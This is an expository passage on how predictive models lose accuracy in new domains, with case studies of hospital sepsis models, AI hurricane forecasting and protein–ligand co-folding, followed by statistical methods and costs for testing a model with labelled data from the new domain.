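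The team's Karandeep Singh traced the gap mainly to the labels, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model also took antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion. The collapsed-lung model relied on chest tubes in much the same way.

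Singh added that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, given its definition of sepsis. The Michigan team had changed both the hospital and the definition, and the model might have scored almost as badly at the hospitals where Epic developed it if Epic had used Michigan's stricter definition. This failure of external validation is therefore weaker evidence that performance drops when a model moves between hospitals than it first appears.

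### The same model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is built from decision trees, and each hospital can fine-tune it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The last two columns are calculated with each system's alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

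| Health system | Sepsis rate | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Alert threshold | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that infections caught outside hospital are easier to recognise than those that develop in patients who are already ill with something else. The thresholds also varied widely. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients, who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before the hospital had the blood count that the model needs.

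All four systems had already fine-tuned the model on their own patients, so these scores do not show how it would perform in an unfamiliar hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first version's coefficients were fixed, which makes its scores more informative about that. Wong and colleagues ran the first version silently on the same patients, using one definition of sepsis, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Since the model and the definition were constant, the difference must come from the patients and from how each hospital treats and records them. In other external tests, the first version's AUROC had ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

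The second version beat the first at every site. The two differed in labels, model type and local training, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

### How large a drop is typical

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 included a test at a hospital that had supplied no development data. AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospitals, with extreme results given less weight. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases, and by 0.391 in the worst. It rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5% of cases, which suggests that patients at those new hospitals were easier to rank.

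The review's results also help to test whether the explanation for the sepsis model's failure applies more widely. If inconsistent labels usually caused these drops, models that predict death should transfer better than others, because hospitals agree on who has died. Rockenschaub and colleagues found a difference of only 0.003, with an uncertainty of about 0.02 either way. That uncertainty is fairly large compared with the average drop of 0.037, but the result suggests that labels are not the main problem for most intensive care models.

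Of the 84 studies, 70 used at least one of two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, and 36 used no other data. The average therefore describes transfer between a few well-studied datasets and may not hold for a hospital in another country.

Other reviews pool internal and external scores separately, with confusing results:

| Models that predict | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
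| Low body temperature during surgery | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 0.839 | 0.830 |
| Course of ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The first row comes from a review of 28 studies, which Yesil (2026) summarises in *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation*. The second comes from *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* and the third from *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis*. The colitis models probably did not improve at new hospitals. Only 6 of the 30 colitis studies included both internal and external tests, so the two averages mostly describe different models. Leaving out one small study also lowered the internal average to 0.78. Rockenschaub and colleagues compared internal and external results for the same models, which is much better evidence.

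Evans's *The Home Field Algorithm* reports the results of a review by Chen, Li and Lin of 171 studies of medical AI that regulators had approved or clinics were using. The models' accuracy was 82.9% in tests in the country or city where developers had built them, and 74.1% elsewhere. These figures come from different groups of studies, so clinicians' accuracy in each group is a useful control. Clinicians scored 77.3% in the first group and 76.3% in the second, which suggests that the cases elsewhere were not simply harder.

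AUROC can also hide a failure, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model trained on Asian data to identify high-risk pregnancies. On 382 records from three Nigerian hospitals, its AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, which many clinics would still consider good. But the average gap between the predicted risk and the actual frequency rose from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points, so a clinic that treated every woman above a fixed risk would treat far too many or far too few. Among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged two-thirds of those who were not at high risk. The AUROC in Nigeria also depended on the training data, at 0.920 for models trained on one public collection and 0.816 for models trained on another.

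Even the ranking of models can depend on how far ahead they predict. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* compares several networks at an outside hospital. With no lead time, a network that reads a patient's record in sequence scored 0.864 and a convolutional network scored 0.818. For predictions three days ahead, the sequential network fell to 0.631 and the convolutional network fell only to 0.759.

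### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather researchers can run a cleaner experiment by retraining a model on data that excludes one kind of weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a network that takes 20 atmospheric variables across the globe and predicts their values six hours later. It makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as the next input. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

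Tropical cyclones with lower central pressure are stronger. The researchers removed every training snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms, and a quarter of the data. They also made versions of the training set with different snapshots removed. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

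| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | about the same |
| All Category 3–5 storms | intensification stalls near 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms in one ocean basin | storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. Networks trained on strong storms forecast this fairly well, though about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure then staying above 980 hPa. When these networks started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they also predicted that it would weaken. This resembles the drift that Kang and colleagues found in image and text models.

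The problem did not show up in standard scores, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones.

The networks' training data included many storms with pressures just as low, but these were outside the tropics and lacked the other features of a tropical cyclone. Such storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. Low pressure is also a much less reliable sign of strong wind outside the tropics.

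Strong cyclones in another ocean helped much more. Networks trained without strong storms in the Western Pacific forecast that all the test storms there would intensify, and they matched the fully trained networks on 3 of 13. Removing strong storms from the North Atlantic gave a similar result. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly encode location and a network could have tied strong storms to particular places. For the network, forecasting a Category 5 storm in a basin with no strong storms in the training data was closer to interpolation between similar storms elsewhere than to extrapolation.

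The researchers also checked whether the forecasts kept the balance found in real cyclones, where the inward push of the pressure difference nearly equals the outward effects of rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the fully trained networks departed from this balance about as much as forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms. The fully trained networks' advantage therefore did not come from learning the balance, and they seem to have relied on having seen similar storms. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share this weakness because they learn in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet, an early model that needs relatively little computing power. Each of their 25 networks took about a week to train on four processors.

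### DeepMind's record on real hurricanes

Newer models have done very well on recent storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared Google DeepMind's model FGN with the leading European physics-based system, which runs many simulations from slightly different starting points. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went. According to an opinion article in the Miami Herald, DeepMind's model outperformed almost every physics-based model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center in that year's Atlantic season.

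This record is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, because FGN's training data included strong storms and a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. FourCastNet also predicted paths well, even with no strong storms in its training data. Unusual paths are a harder test. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall from 2020 to 2024, but not on rare sudden turns.

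FGN tends to underestimate peak winds, but it may be reproducing training labels that are too low rather than failing to extrapolate. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds. FGN learned mainly from ERA5, and its storms stayed close to ERA5's in strength even after fine-tuning on analyses with stronger winds.

### Sorting molecules by familiarity

In chemistry, researchers can measure how closely each test case resembles the training data. Drug designers want to know where and how a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, binds to a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of the two together, and are trained on experimentally measured structures from the Protein Data Bank.

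The benchmark Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures that postdate the co-folding models' training cut-off. It scores how similar each ligand is to its nearest match in the training set, based on shape, chemical features and binding site. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) cites the benchmark's main finding that the models largely memorise ligand poses.

Four co-folding models each failed on more than two-thirds of the least familiar ligands, those with similarity below 20 out of 100. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 got 26 of 90 such ligands right, ESMFold2 25, Protenix 19 and OpenDDE 14. These success rates are low even though each model made 25 predictions per ligand and was scored on the one with the highest confidence. With only 90 ligands, each rate has a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points, so the order of the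 models is uncertain.

Some of the errors seem to come from a heuristic of putting the ligand in a pocket that is often occupied in the training data. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a rival model, describes cases where both Pearl and another model, Boltz-2, did this although the ligand binds elsewhere. One of these ligands was a drug-like molecule that blocks an enzyme of the COVID-19 virus. The models sometimes put the ligand in the commonly occupied pocket even when the protein shape they had predicted left no room for it there.

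A fall in accuracy with distance from the training set is weaker evidence of memorisation than such errors, since unfamiliar ligands may also be harder to place. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* points out that the benchmark measures how similar the correct structure is to the training set, not how similar the model's prediction is. If a model copies, its wrong predictions should resemble training structures, and testing this requires a similarity score for each prediction.

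The choice of distance measure also matters. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) uses three for this benchmark, based on the protein's sequence, the ligand's chemical make-up and the benchmark's own score. A case can be new by one measure and not by another. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests predictions of how strongly a ligand binds, accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was familiar. The ligand's similarity to training ligands made no detectable difference overall, and within unfamiliar families accuracy was somewhat higher for new ligands. A test set of new ligands for well-known proteins may therefore require little extrapolation for this task. This does not conflict with the results on position, because predicting position is a different task.

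The same caution applies to materials. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) tests models on held-out groups of materials that contain a given element, contain any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or share a type of crystal structure. Leaving out one element still leaves its chemical relatives in the training set, much as leaving out one ocean basin left similar storms from other basins. Holding out a whole column removes the closest relatives too, so it is probably a stricter test.

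### How long the labels take

Weather forecasters can check a five-day forecast after five days, at almost no extra cost, and the forecast does not affect the weather. But rare events still provide few cases to check. Sun and colleagues had only 20 storms of the highest category from six years of global weather, because few were strong enough in ERA5.

The time it takes to check a prediction varies more in medicine. The intensive care models predict events at most seven days ahead, but a prediction that a patient's kidneys will fail may take years to check. By then, treatment may have changed and the hospital may have replaced the model.

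A model's predictions can also affect medical labels. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An untreated case therefore counted as no sepsis, and an alert could prompt the orders that later confirmed it. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, so a large effect on the labels is unlikely. But the old model had already been raising alerts at all four systems, so the labels may be distorted in the same way in both periods.

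Preparing a sample of a protein with its ligand and measuring the structure in a laboratory is slow and expensive. Researchers also choose which structures to study, and their choices probably favour proteins that already interest drug companies. A model's accuracy on new entries in the Protein Data Bank may therefore overstate its accuracy on a protein that nobody has worked on.

### Causes and selective reporting

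Unlike experiments on invented tasks, field tests measure accuracy under a shift that really happened, on cases where errors matter. However, they rarely isolate the cause of the errors. Sun and colleagues could attribute their network's errors to the missing storms because their control networks lost as much data but kept the strong storms. A hospital study has no such control. *Beyond AUC* recommends comparing the two groups of patients by their mix of illnesses, how staff took measurements, treatment, the definition of the outcome and missing data. This narrows down the possible causes, but two hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once.

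Published results may also be a biased sample. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found that only 21 had tested a model on external data. Another 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test. In radiology, *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, published by Radiology Business, describes a Johns Hopkins review in which 70 of 86 algorithms did worse on external data. That count includes only algorithms whose external tests had been written up.

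The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Developers have a reason not to publish a large drop in their own model's accuracy, while independent researchers may find it easier to publish a famous product's striking failure than its unremarkable success. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw no obvious publication bias in intensive care, but they could only examine models that somebody had chosen to test. The average drop they found, 0.037, could be larger or smaller than the drop for models in the other 488 studies they identified, none of which tested a model at a new hospital.

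## Testing with labelled data from the new domain, and what it costs

A hospital that wants to use a model cannot rely on the model's results at other hospitals, because performance can change by very different amounts from one hospital to the next. The most direct check is to run the model on some of the hospital's own patients, have experts label the same cases, and count the model's errors. This measures accuracy in the new domain regardless of whether the model has learned an abstraction or a heuristic that still works there. The main obstacle is the cost of having experts label the cases.

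### How many labels a test needs

Suppose that a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from the new domain, labels them, and finds that the model gets a fraction $a$ of them right. The usual 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in that domain is

$$a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

If many testers did this, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. At accuracy $a$, an interval of plus or minus $h$ takes $n=1.96^2\,a(1-a)/h^2$ labels. At 90% accuracy, that is about 865 labels for ±2 percentage points and about 3,460 for ±1 point, because halving the interval takes four times as many labels. At 50% accuracy, ±2 points takes about 2,400. The size of the domain hardly matters, so 865 labels give about the same interval for a million scans as for 50,000.

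The labelled sample has to be random. A hospital may already have reliable labels for patients whose doctors ordered a further test, but doctors order those tests for patients they are worried about. The model's accuracy on these patients can differ from its accuracy on everyone else, and adding more of them narrows the confidence interval without bringing it closer to the accuracy across all patients.

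Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises comparing two models by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. Suppose one model gets 90% of 1,000 questions right and another gets 88%. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval of ±2.7 points around the two-point gap, so the better score could easily be luck. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the paired interval is only ±1.9 points. Published comparisons often omit such intervals, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating them.

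The formula fails when the sample contains no failures, because it then gives an interval of zero width. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ examples is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 labelled examples with no failures. If one failure turns up, the tester needs about 4,740 in total.

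A perfect score on 3,000 examples is weak evidence that a model handles rare inputs correctly. If the model always fails on a kind of input that occurs once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing no such inputs. A tester who suspects a particular weakness, perhaps from inspecting the network, should separately collect inputs that would expose it.

### Rare outcomes

If only 2% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate, so the test set needs enough patients with the disease, which medical researchers call events. A random sample of 500 patients would contain about ten events. If the model detected eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share it detects would run from 44% to 97%.

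In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) used the records of more than 2 million patients at British general practices to test six published models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or diabetes. For each model, they drew 10,000 random samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events, and compared the results with those for the full data. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. At 2% prevalence, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients. At the NIH, where 1.2% of the X-rays had a positive label, it would mean about 8,300 to 16,700 scans.

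Small tests can also make a model look excellent by chance. Collins and colleagues cite a study of deaths after chest surgery that reported a score equivalent to an AUROC of 0.95, based on eight deaths. Another study had only one event and reported a perfect score, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

The rule of 100 to 200 events is easy to use, but the right number depends on the model, the patients and the measure. Estimating AUROC takes relatively few events because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Estimating calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, often takes more. A common measure is the calibration slope, the coefficient in a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks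 too low.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, replace the rule with a calculation. The researcher decides how precisely to estimate each performance measure, calculates the sample size each one needs, and uses the largest. Their example model predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and 43% of those patients did. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, find the sample size by simulating many validation studies. They apply the method to a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins, which 22% of the patients had.

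| Patients needed for | COVID-19 model | Blood clot model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 events | 233 to 466 | 461 to 922 |
| AUROC within ±0.05 | 347 | 385 |
| Calibration slope within ±0.15 | 949 | – |
| Calibration slope within ±0.10 | 2,137 | 2,430 |

The old rule gives about the right number of patients for AUROC in both cases, but far too few for the calibration slope. Riley and colleagues consider 949 patients a sensible target for the COVID-19 model. Recruiting 2,137 would narrow the slope's interval, but would add little to the precision of the predicted risks and might not justify the extra cost.

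In *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) derive sample-size formulas that don't require simulation. Across the models and prevalences they consider, a test needs 60 to 170 events to estimate AUROC with a standard error below 0.025, and 40 to 280 to estimate the calibration slope with a standard error below 0.15. Rarer conditions need fewer events for the same precision, because each event comes with more healthy patients for comparison, but they still need more patients in total.

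All these calculations require the researcher to guess in advance how common the condition is in the new domain and how widely the model's predicted risks will vary there. Riley and colleagues suggest starting from the values in the study that developed the model, but these are least reliable when the new domain is very different from that study's. When Snell and colleagues assumed a population in which only 13% had blood clots, the required sample size rose from 2,430 to 3,156. A small pilot study can improve the guess, and its patients can count towards the final sample.

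### Many patients, few hospitals

A developer who wants to sell a model to hospitals in general needs to know how it does across hospitals. Patients at one hospital share its scanners, staff and habits, so the model's results on them tend to be alike. A standard formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{kn}{1+\rho(n-1)},$$

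where $k$ is the number of hospitals, $n$ is the number of patients from each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for two patients at the same hospital. With ten hospitals, 200 patients from each and a correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 10.95. The 2,000 patients are therefore worth about 183 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the interval widens from ±1.3 points to ±4.3.

A correlation of 0.05 sounds small. But at 90% average accuracy, it means that accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. Collecting more patients from the same hospitals does almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty this causes:

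| Hospitals | Patients from each | Labels | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 183 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 198 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1,026 |

With ten hospitals, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, however many patients each supplies. Spreading the original 2,000 labels over 100 hospitals would make the effective sample more than five times as large. The correlation doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants to know how the model does on its own patients, and its own 200 labels give an interval of about ±4 points.

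The same problem affects tests of language models. Miller analysed DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions.

Statisticians can estimate such errors from the data without assuming a value for the correlation, but the usual method needs many clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, below which the estimated errors tend to be too small. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Few studies of medical models include close to 50 hospitals.

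### Leaving one domain out

A developer with labelled data from several domains can test how a model handles an unseen domain without collecting more data. In leave-one-domain-out testing, the developer trains a model on every domain but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain, which means training as many models as there are domains. DomainBed uses this procedure. Aguilar and colleagues did something similar for numerical inputs by holding back a labelled strip at the edge of the training range.

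The scores show how much accuracy varies as well as its average. Suppose that models tested on five left-out hospitals score 92%, 90%, 88%, 85% and 75%. The average is 86% and the standard deviation $s$ is 6.7 points. If the hospitals are a random sample from a population in which accuracy is normally distributed, a 95% interval for the score at the next hospital is

$$\bar a\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac1k},$$

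where $k=5$ and $t=2.78$, a value from Student's $t$ distribution that allows for the small number of hospitals. The result is ±20 points, or anything from 66% to 100%. The interval for the average over all such hospitals is much narrower, from 78% to 94%. A developer who reports only the second interval gives a hospital a misleading idea of what to expect.

Both intervals are approximate, since any two of the five models share most of their training data. A bigger concern is that they assume the next hospital resembles a random draw from the same population. The hospitals in a dataset are often large teaching hospitals that agreed to share records, and a rural clinic in another country does not belong to that group. In the storm experiments, leaving out one ocean at a time would not have shown how badly the networks did when their training data contained no strong storms.

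Testers can partly deal with this by leaving out groups of related domains, such as all the hospitals in one country. Collins and colleagues point out that success in varied settings makes success in a related but untested one more likely. This is reasonable, but it depends on what counts as "related", which testers can't determine from the scores.

### Choosing which inputs to label

With random sampling, most labels go to easy cases. If a model is almost certainly right about 90% of scans, labelling those scans mostly confirms what the tester expected. In *active testing*, the tester starts with a pool of unlabelled inputs and chooses the ones whose labels should be most informative.

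Simply labelling the hardest inputs would make the model look worse than it is. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, avoid this by choosing inputs at random but with unequal probabilities, then giving less weight to those that were more likely to be chosen. Suppose the pool has $N$ inputs and the tester can afford $M$ labels. At step $m$, the tester picks input $i_m$ with probability $q_m(i_m)$ and observes its loss $\ell_{i_m}$, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise if the aim is to measure accuracy. The estimate is

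$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+c_m\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m(i_m)}-1\right).$$

LURE stands for "levelled unbiased risk estimator". Here $u_m=1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability of selecting each remaining input under random sampling, and $c_m=(N-M)/(N-m)$ is close to 1 when the pool is much larger than the number of labels. If every input has probability $u_m$, every weight equals 1. In a large pool, an input with twice that probability gets a weight of about one half. If every remaining input has some chance of being selected, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the average loss over the whole pool.

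Ideally, the tester would choose each input with a probability proportional to its loss, and a single label would then give the exact average loss. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so the tester predicts them with a helper model, called a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate correctly predicts that the tested model errs on 40% of a hard tenth of the scans and 2% of the rest, or 5.8% overall. A good strategy is to choose each scan in proportion to the square root of its predicted error rate. A third of the labels then go to the hard tenth, and the test needs about 40% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

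Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for large language models. Earlier versions often retrained the helper as new labels came in. Berrada and colleagues instead gave the helper a few labelled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on four kinds of text classification, including film reviews and hate speech.

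With up to 400 labels, the squared error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so about a third fewer labels would give the same error as random sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model was also useful for testing the 70-billion-parameter model.

The method did badly on film reviews when the larger model served as its own helper, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. Of the 45 examples where the model's loss was highest, 75% were mislabelled. A capable helper makes confident predictions on such examples, so its estimate of the loss is small and the method rarely selects them. When it does select one, the very large loss probably gets a very large weight. Removing these 45 examples reduced the problem, and removing the 136 with the highest loss solved it, but a tester in a new domain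 would first have to find out that the labels were wrong.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes the usual aim as estimating the loss over a pool from a small number of labels. Active surrogate estimators average the helper's predicted losses over the whole pool, instead of weighting the observed losses, and use the labels to improve the helper. They can do well with very few labels, but any remaining error in the helper carries over directly into the estimate. In Berrada and colleagues' experiments with fixed helpers that needed little compute, this method was usually less accurate than LURE.

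### Using predicted labels as well

A helper model can also predict labels for the unlabelled inputs, but treating those predictions as correct would bias the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name, which uses a small set of true labels to measure the bias and remove it.

Let $z_i$ be 1 if the model under test is right about input $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $h_i$ be the same thing judged by the helper's label. With $n$ inputs that have true labels and $N$ others that don't, the estimated accuracy is

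$$\hat a=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}h_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-h_i).$$

The first term is the helper's estimate of the model's accuracy, and the second corrects for the helper's mistakes. Suppose the helper's estimate is 92% on 10,000 unlabelled scans. On 300 scans with expert labels, its estimate is 91%, but the model's accuracy against those labels is 86%. The correction is −5 points, so the final estimate is 92 − 5 = 87%.

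How many expert labels this saves depends on how often the helper and the experts disagree about whether the model is right. If they disagree on 9% of the scans, the interval is ±3.4 points, compared with ±3.9 from the 300 labels alone. That saves only about a quarter of the labels, even though the helper is right 91% of the time. The saving is small because the model is usually right, so a helper that always judged it right would be correct 86% of the time.

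A poor helper can make the estimate less precise than using the true labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when only a small share of the inputs have labels, the method helps only if the covariance between $z$ and $h$ is more than half the variance of $h$. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying every $h$ by a number $\lambda$ chosen from the data. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the helper, and $\lambda=1$ gives the original method. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.7, which shrinks the interval to ±3.2 points. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the method is essentially never worse than using the labels alone.

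If no helper exists, the tester may have to train one on the same few labels. Using a label both to train the helper and to correct it makes the helper look too accurate and the interval too narrow. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) divide the labelled data into parts and use the labels in each part to correct a helper trained on the others. They found that this gave consistently more precise estimates than reserving some of the labels for training.

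Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine the two approaches. One helper guides the choice of inputs, and another predicts their labels. If $\tilde\ell_i$ is the loss according to the predicted label and $\tilde R$ is its average over the pool, the estimate is

$$\hat R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\Big(\ell_{i_m}-\lambda\big(\tilde\ell_{i_m}-\tilde R\big)\Big).$$

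The subtracted term averages to zero over the pool, so the estimate remains unbiased for a fixed $\lambda$. With the best $\lambda$, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of LURE when inputs are chosen in the same way, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance by 64%. The tester also chooses inputs differently, favouring those where the correction is likely to leave a large remainder.

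In 1,000 trials on each of six datasets, with up to 500 labels, the combined method usually had the smallest error. It also gave confidence intervals, which earlier work on active testing had largely neglected, and these reached the intended coverage in large samples. On both image datasets, random sampling beat ordinary LURE, probably because the helper was bad at predicting losses. None of the six datasets had a deliberate shift between training and test data, so the experiments don't show how much labelling the combined method would save in a new domain.

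### When the helper is wrong too

A domain outside the model's training data may also be outside the helper's. If both learned from Mount Sinai's scans, both may treat a portable X-ray machine as a sign of pneumonia. They would then make the same mistakes at other hospitals, and the helper would mark many of the model's errors as correct.

Active testing would remain unbiased in this case, but it could become less precise than random sampling. In the earlier example, suppose that the overall error rate is still 5.8%, but the model now errs on only 2% of the scans the helper rates as hard and on 6.2% of the others. The test then needs about a third more labels than random sampling, because most of the errors are in scans that the tester rarely chooses, and each error found there has a large weight. Making some of the choices completely at random limits this loss of precision. If a tenth of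 the choices are random, no weight can exceed about 10.

With prediction-powered inference, a bad helper mainly means that the tester saves little or no labelling, provided the true labels are a random sample from the new domain. Using old labels for the correction is much more dangerous. Suppose the helper overrates the model by 5 points at the old hospital and by 15 points at the new one. A tester who applies the old correction to the new hospital's scans will overestimate accuracy by 10 points, and the interval won't reflect this error. Song and colleagues list as one of the method's core assumptions that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same population.

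Choosing a helper that makes different mistakes from the model being tested reduces the risk. Kossen and colleagues found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, can help in testing neural networks. But a different kind of model trained on the same data could still learn the same spurious cue, so training the helper on other hospitals' data is probably safer. A tester can also start with a random sample of labels from the new domain and use a helper only if its predictions are accurate there.

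### What a test costs

Kossen and colleagues note that in scientific work a single label can require expert researchers and weeks of laboratory time. Even labels that take minutes can add up to many hours. If a radiologist needs five minutes per scan, 865 labels take 72 hours and 3,460 take about 290. If two radiologists label each scan to catch mistakes, the total time doubles.

Predicted labels cost much less. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by the language model GPT-4, or 4 cents each. At that price, judging the 10,000 unlabelled cases in the earlier example would cost $400, so the 300 expert labels would probably cost more.

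Paying more for a better helper is not always worthwhile. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how to divide a budget among several helpers with different prices. One task was to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, starting from 250 human judgements. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements correlated no better with people's than those of the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another task, letting the helper reason for longer made its judgements more accurate but did not generally remove its bias, so the true labels were still needed.

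For very large models, just running the test takes a lot of computing time. Berrada and colleagues cite almost 20,000 hours of processor time to evaluate 30 language models on one broad benchmark, or more than 600 hours per model.

Spending more does not always shorten the wait for an outcome. The six models that Collins and colleagues tested predict risk over ten years, so a study that recruited patients today would not have full results for ten years. They could test the models sooner by using records that general practices had kept since 1994. Old records are a practical solution, but they show only how a model would have performed on past patients with past treatments.

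Access to data can also be an obstacle. A hospital that tests a model on its own patients already has the records, but an outside developer needs permission from each hospital. Because patients are clustered by hospital, a test needs fewer labels if it samples a few patients from each of many hospitals rather than many patients from each of a few, so the design that needs the fewest labels may require the most negotiation.

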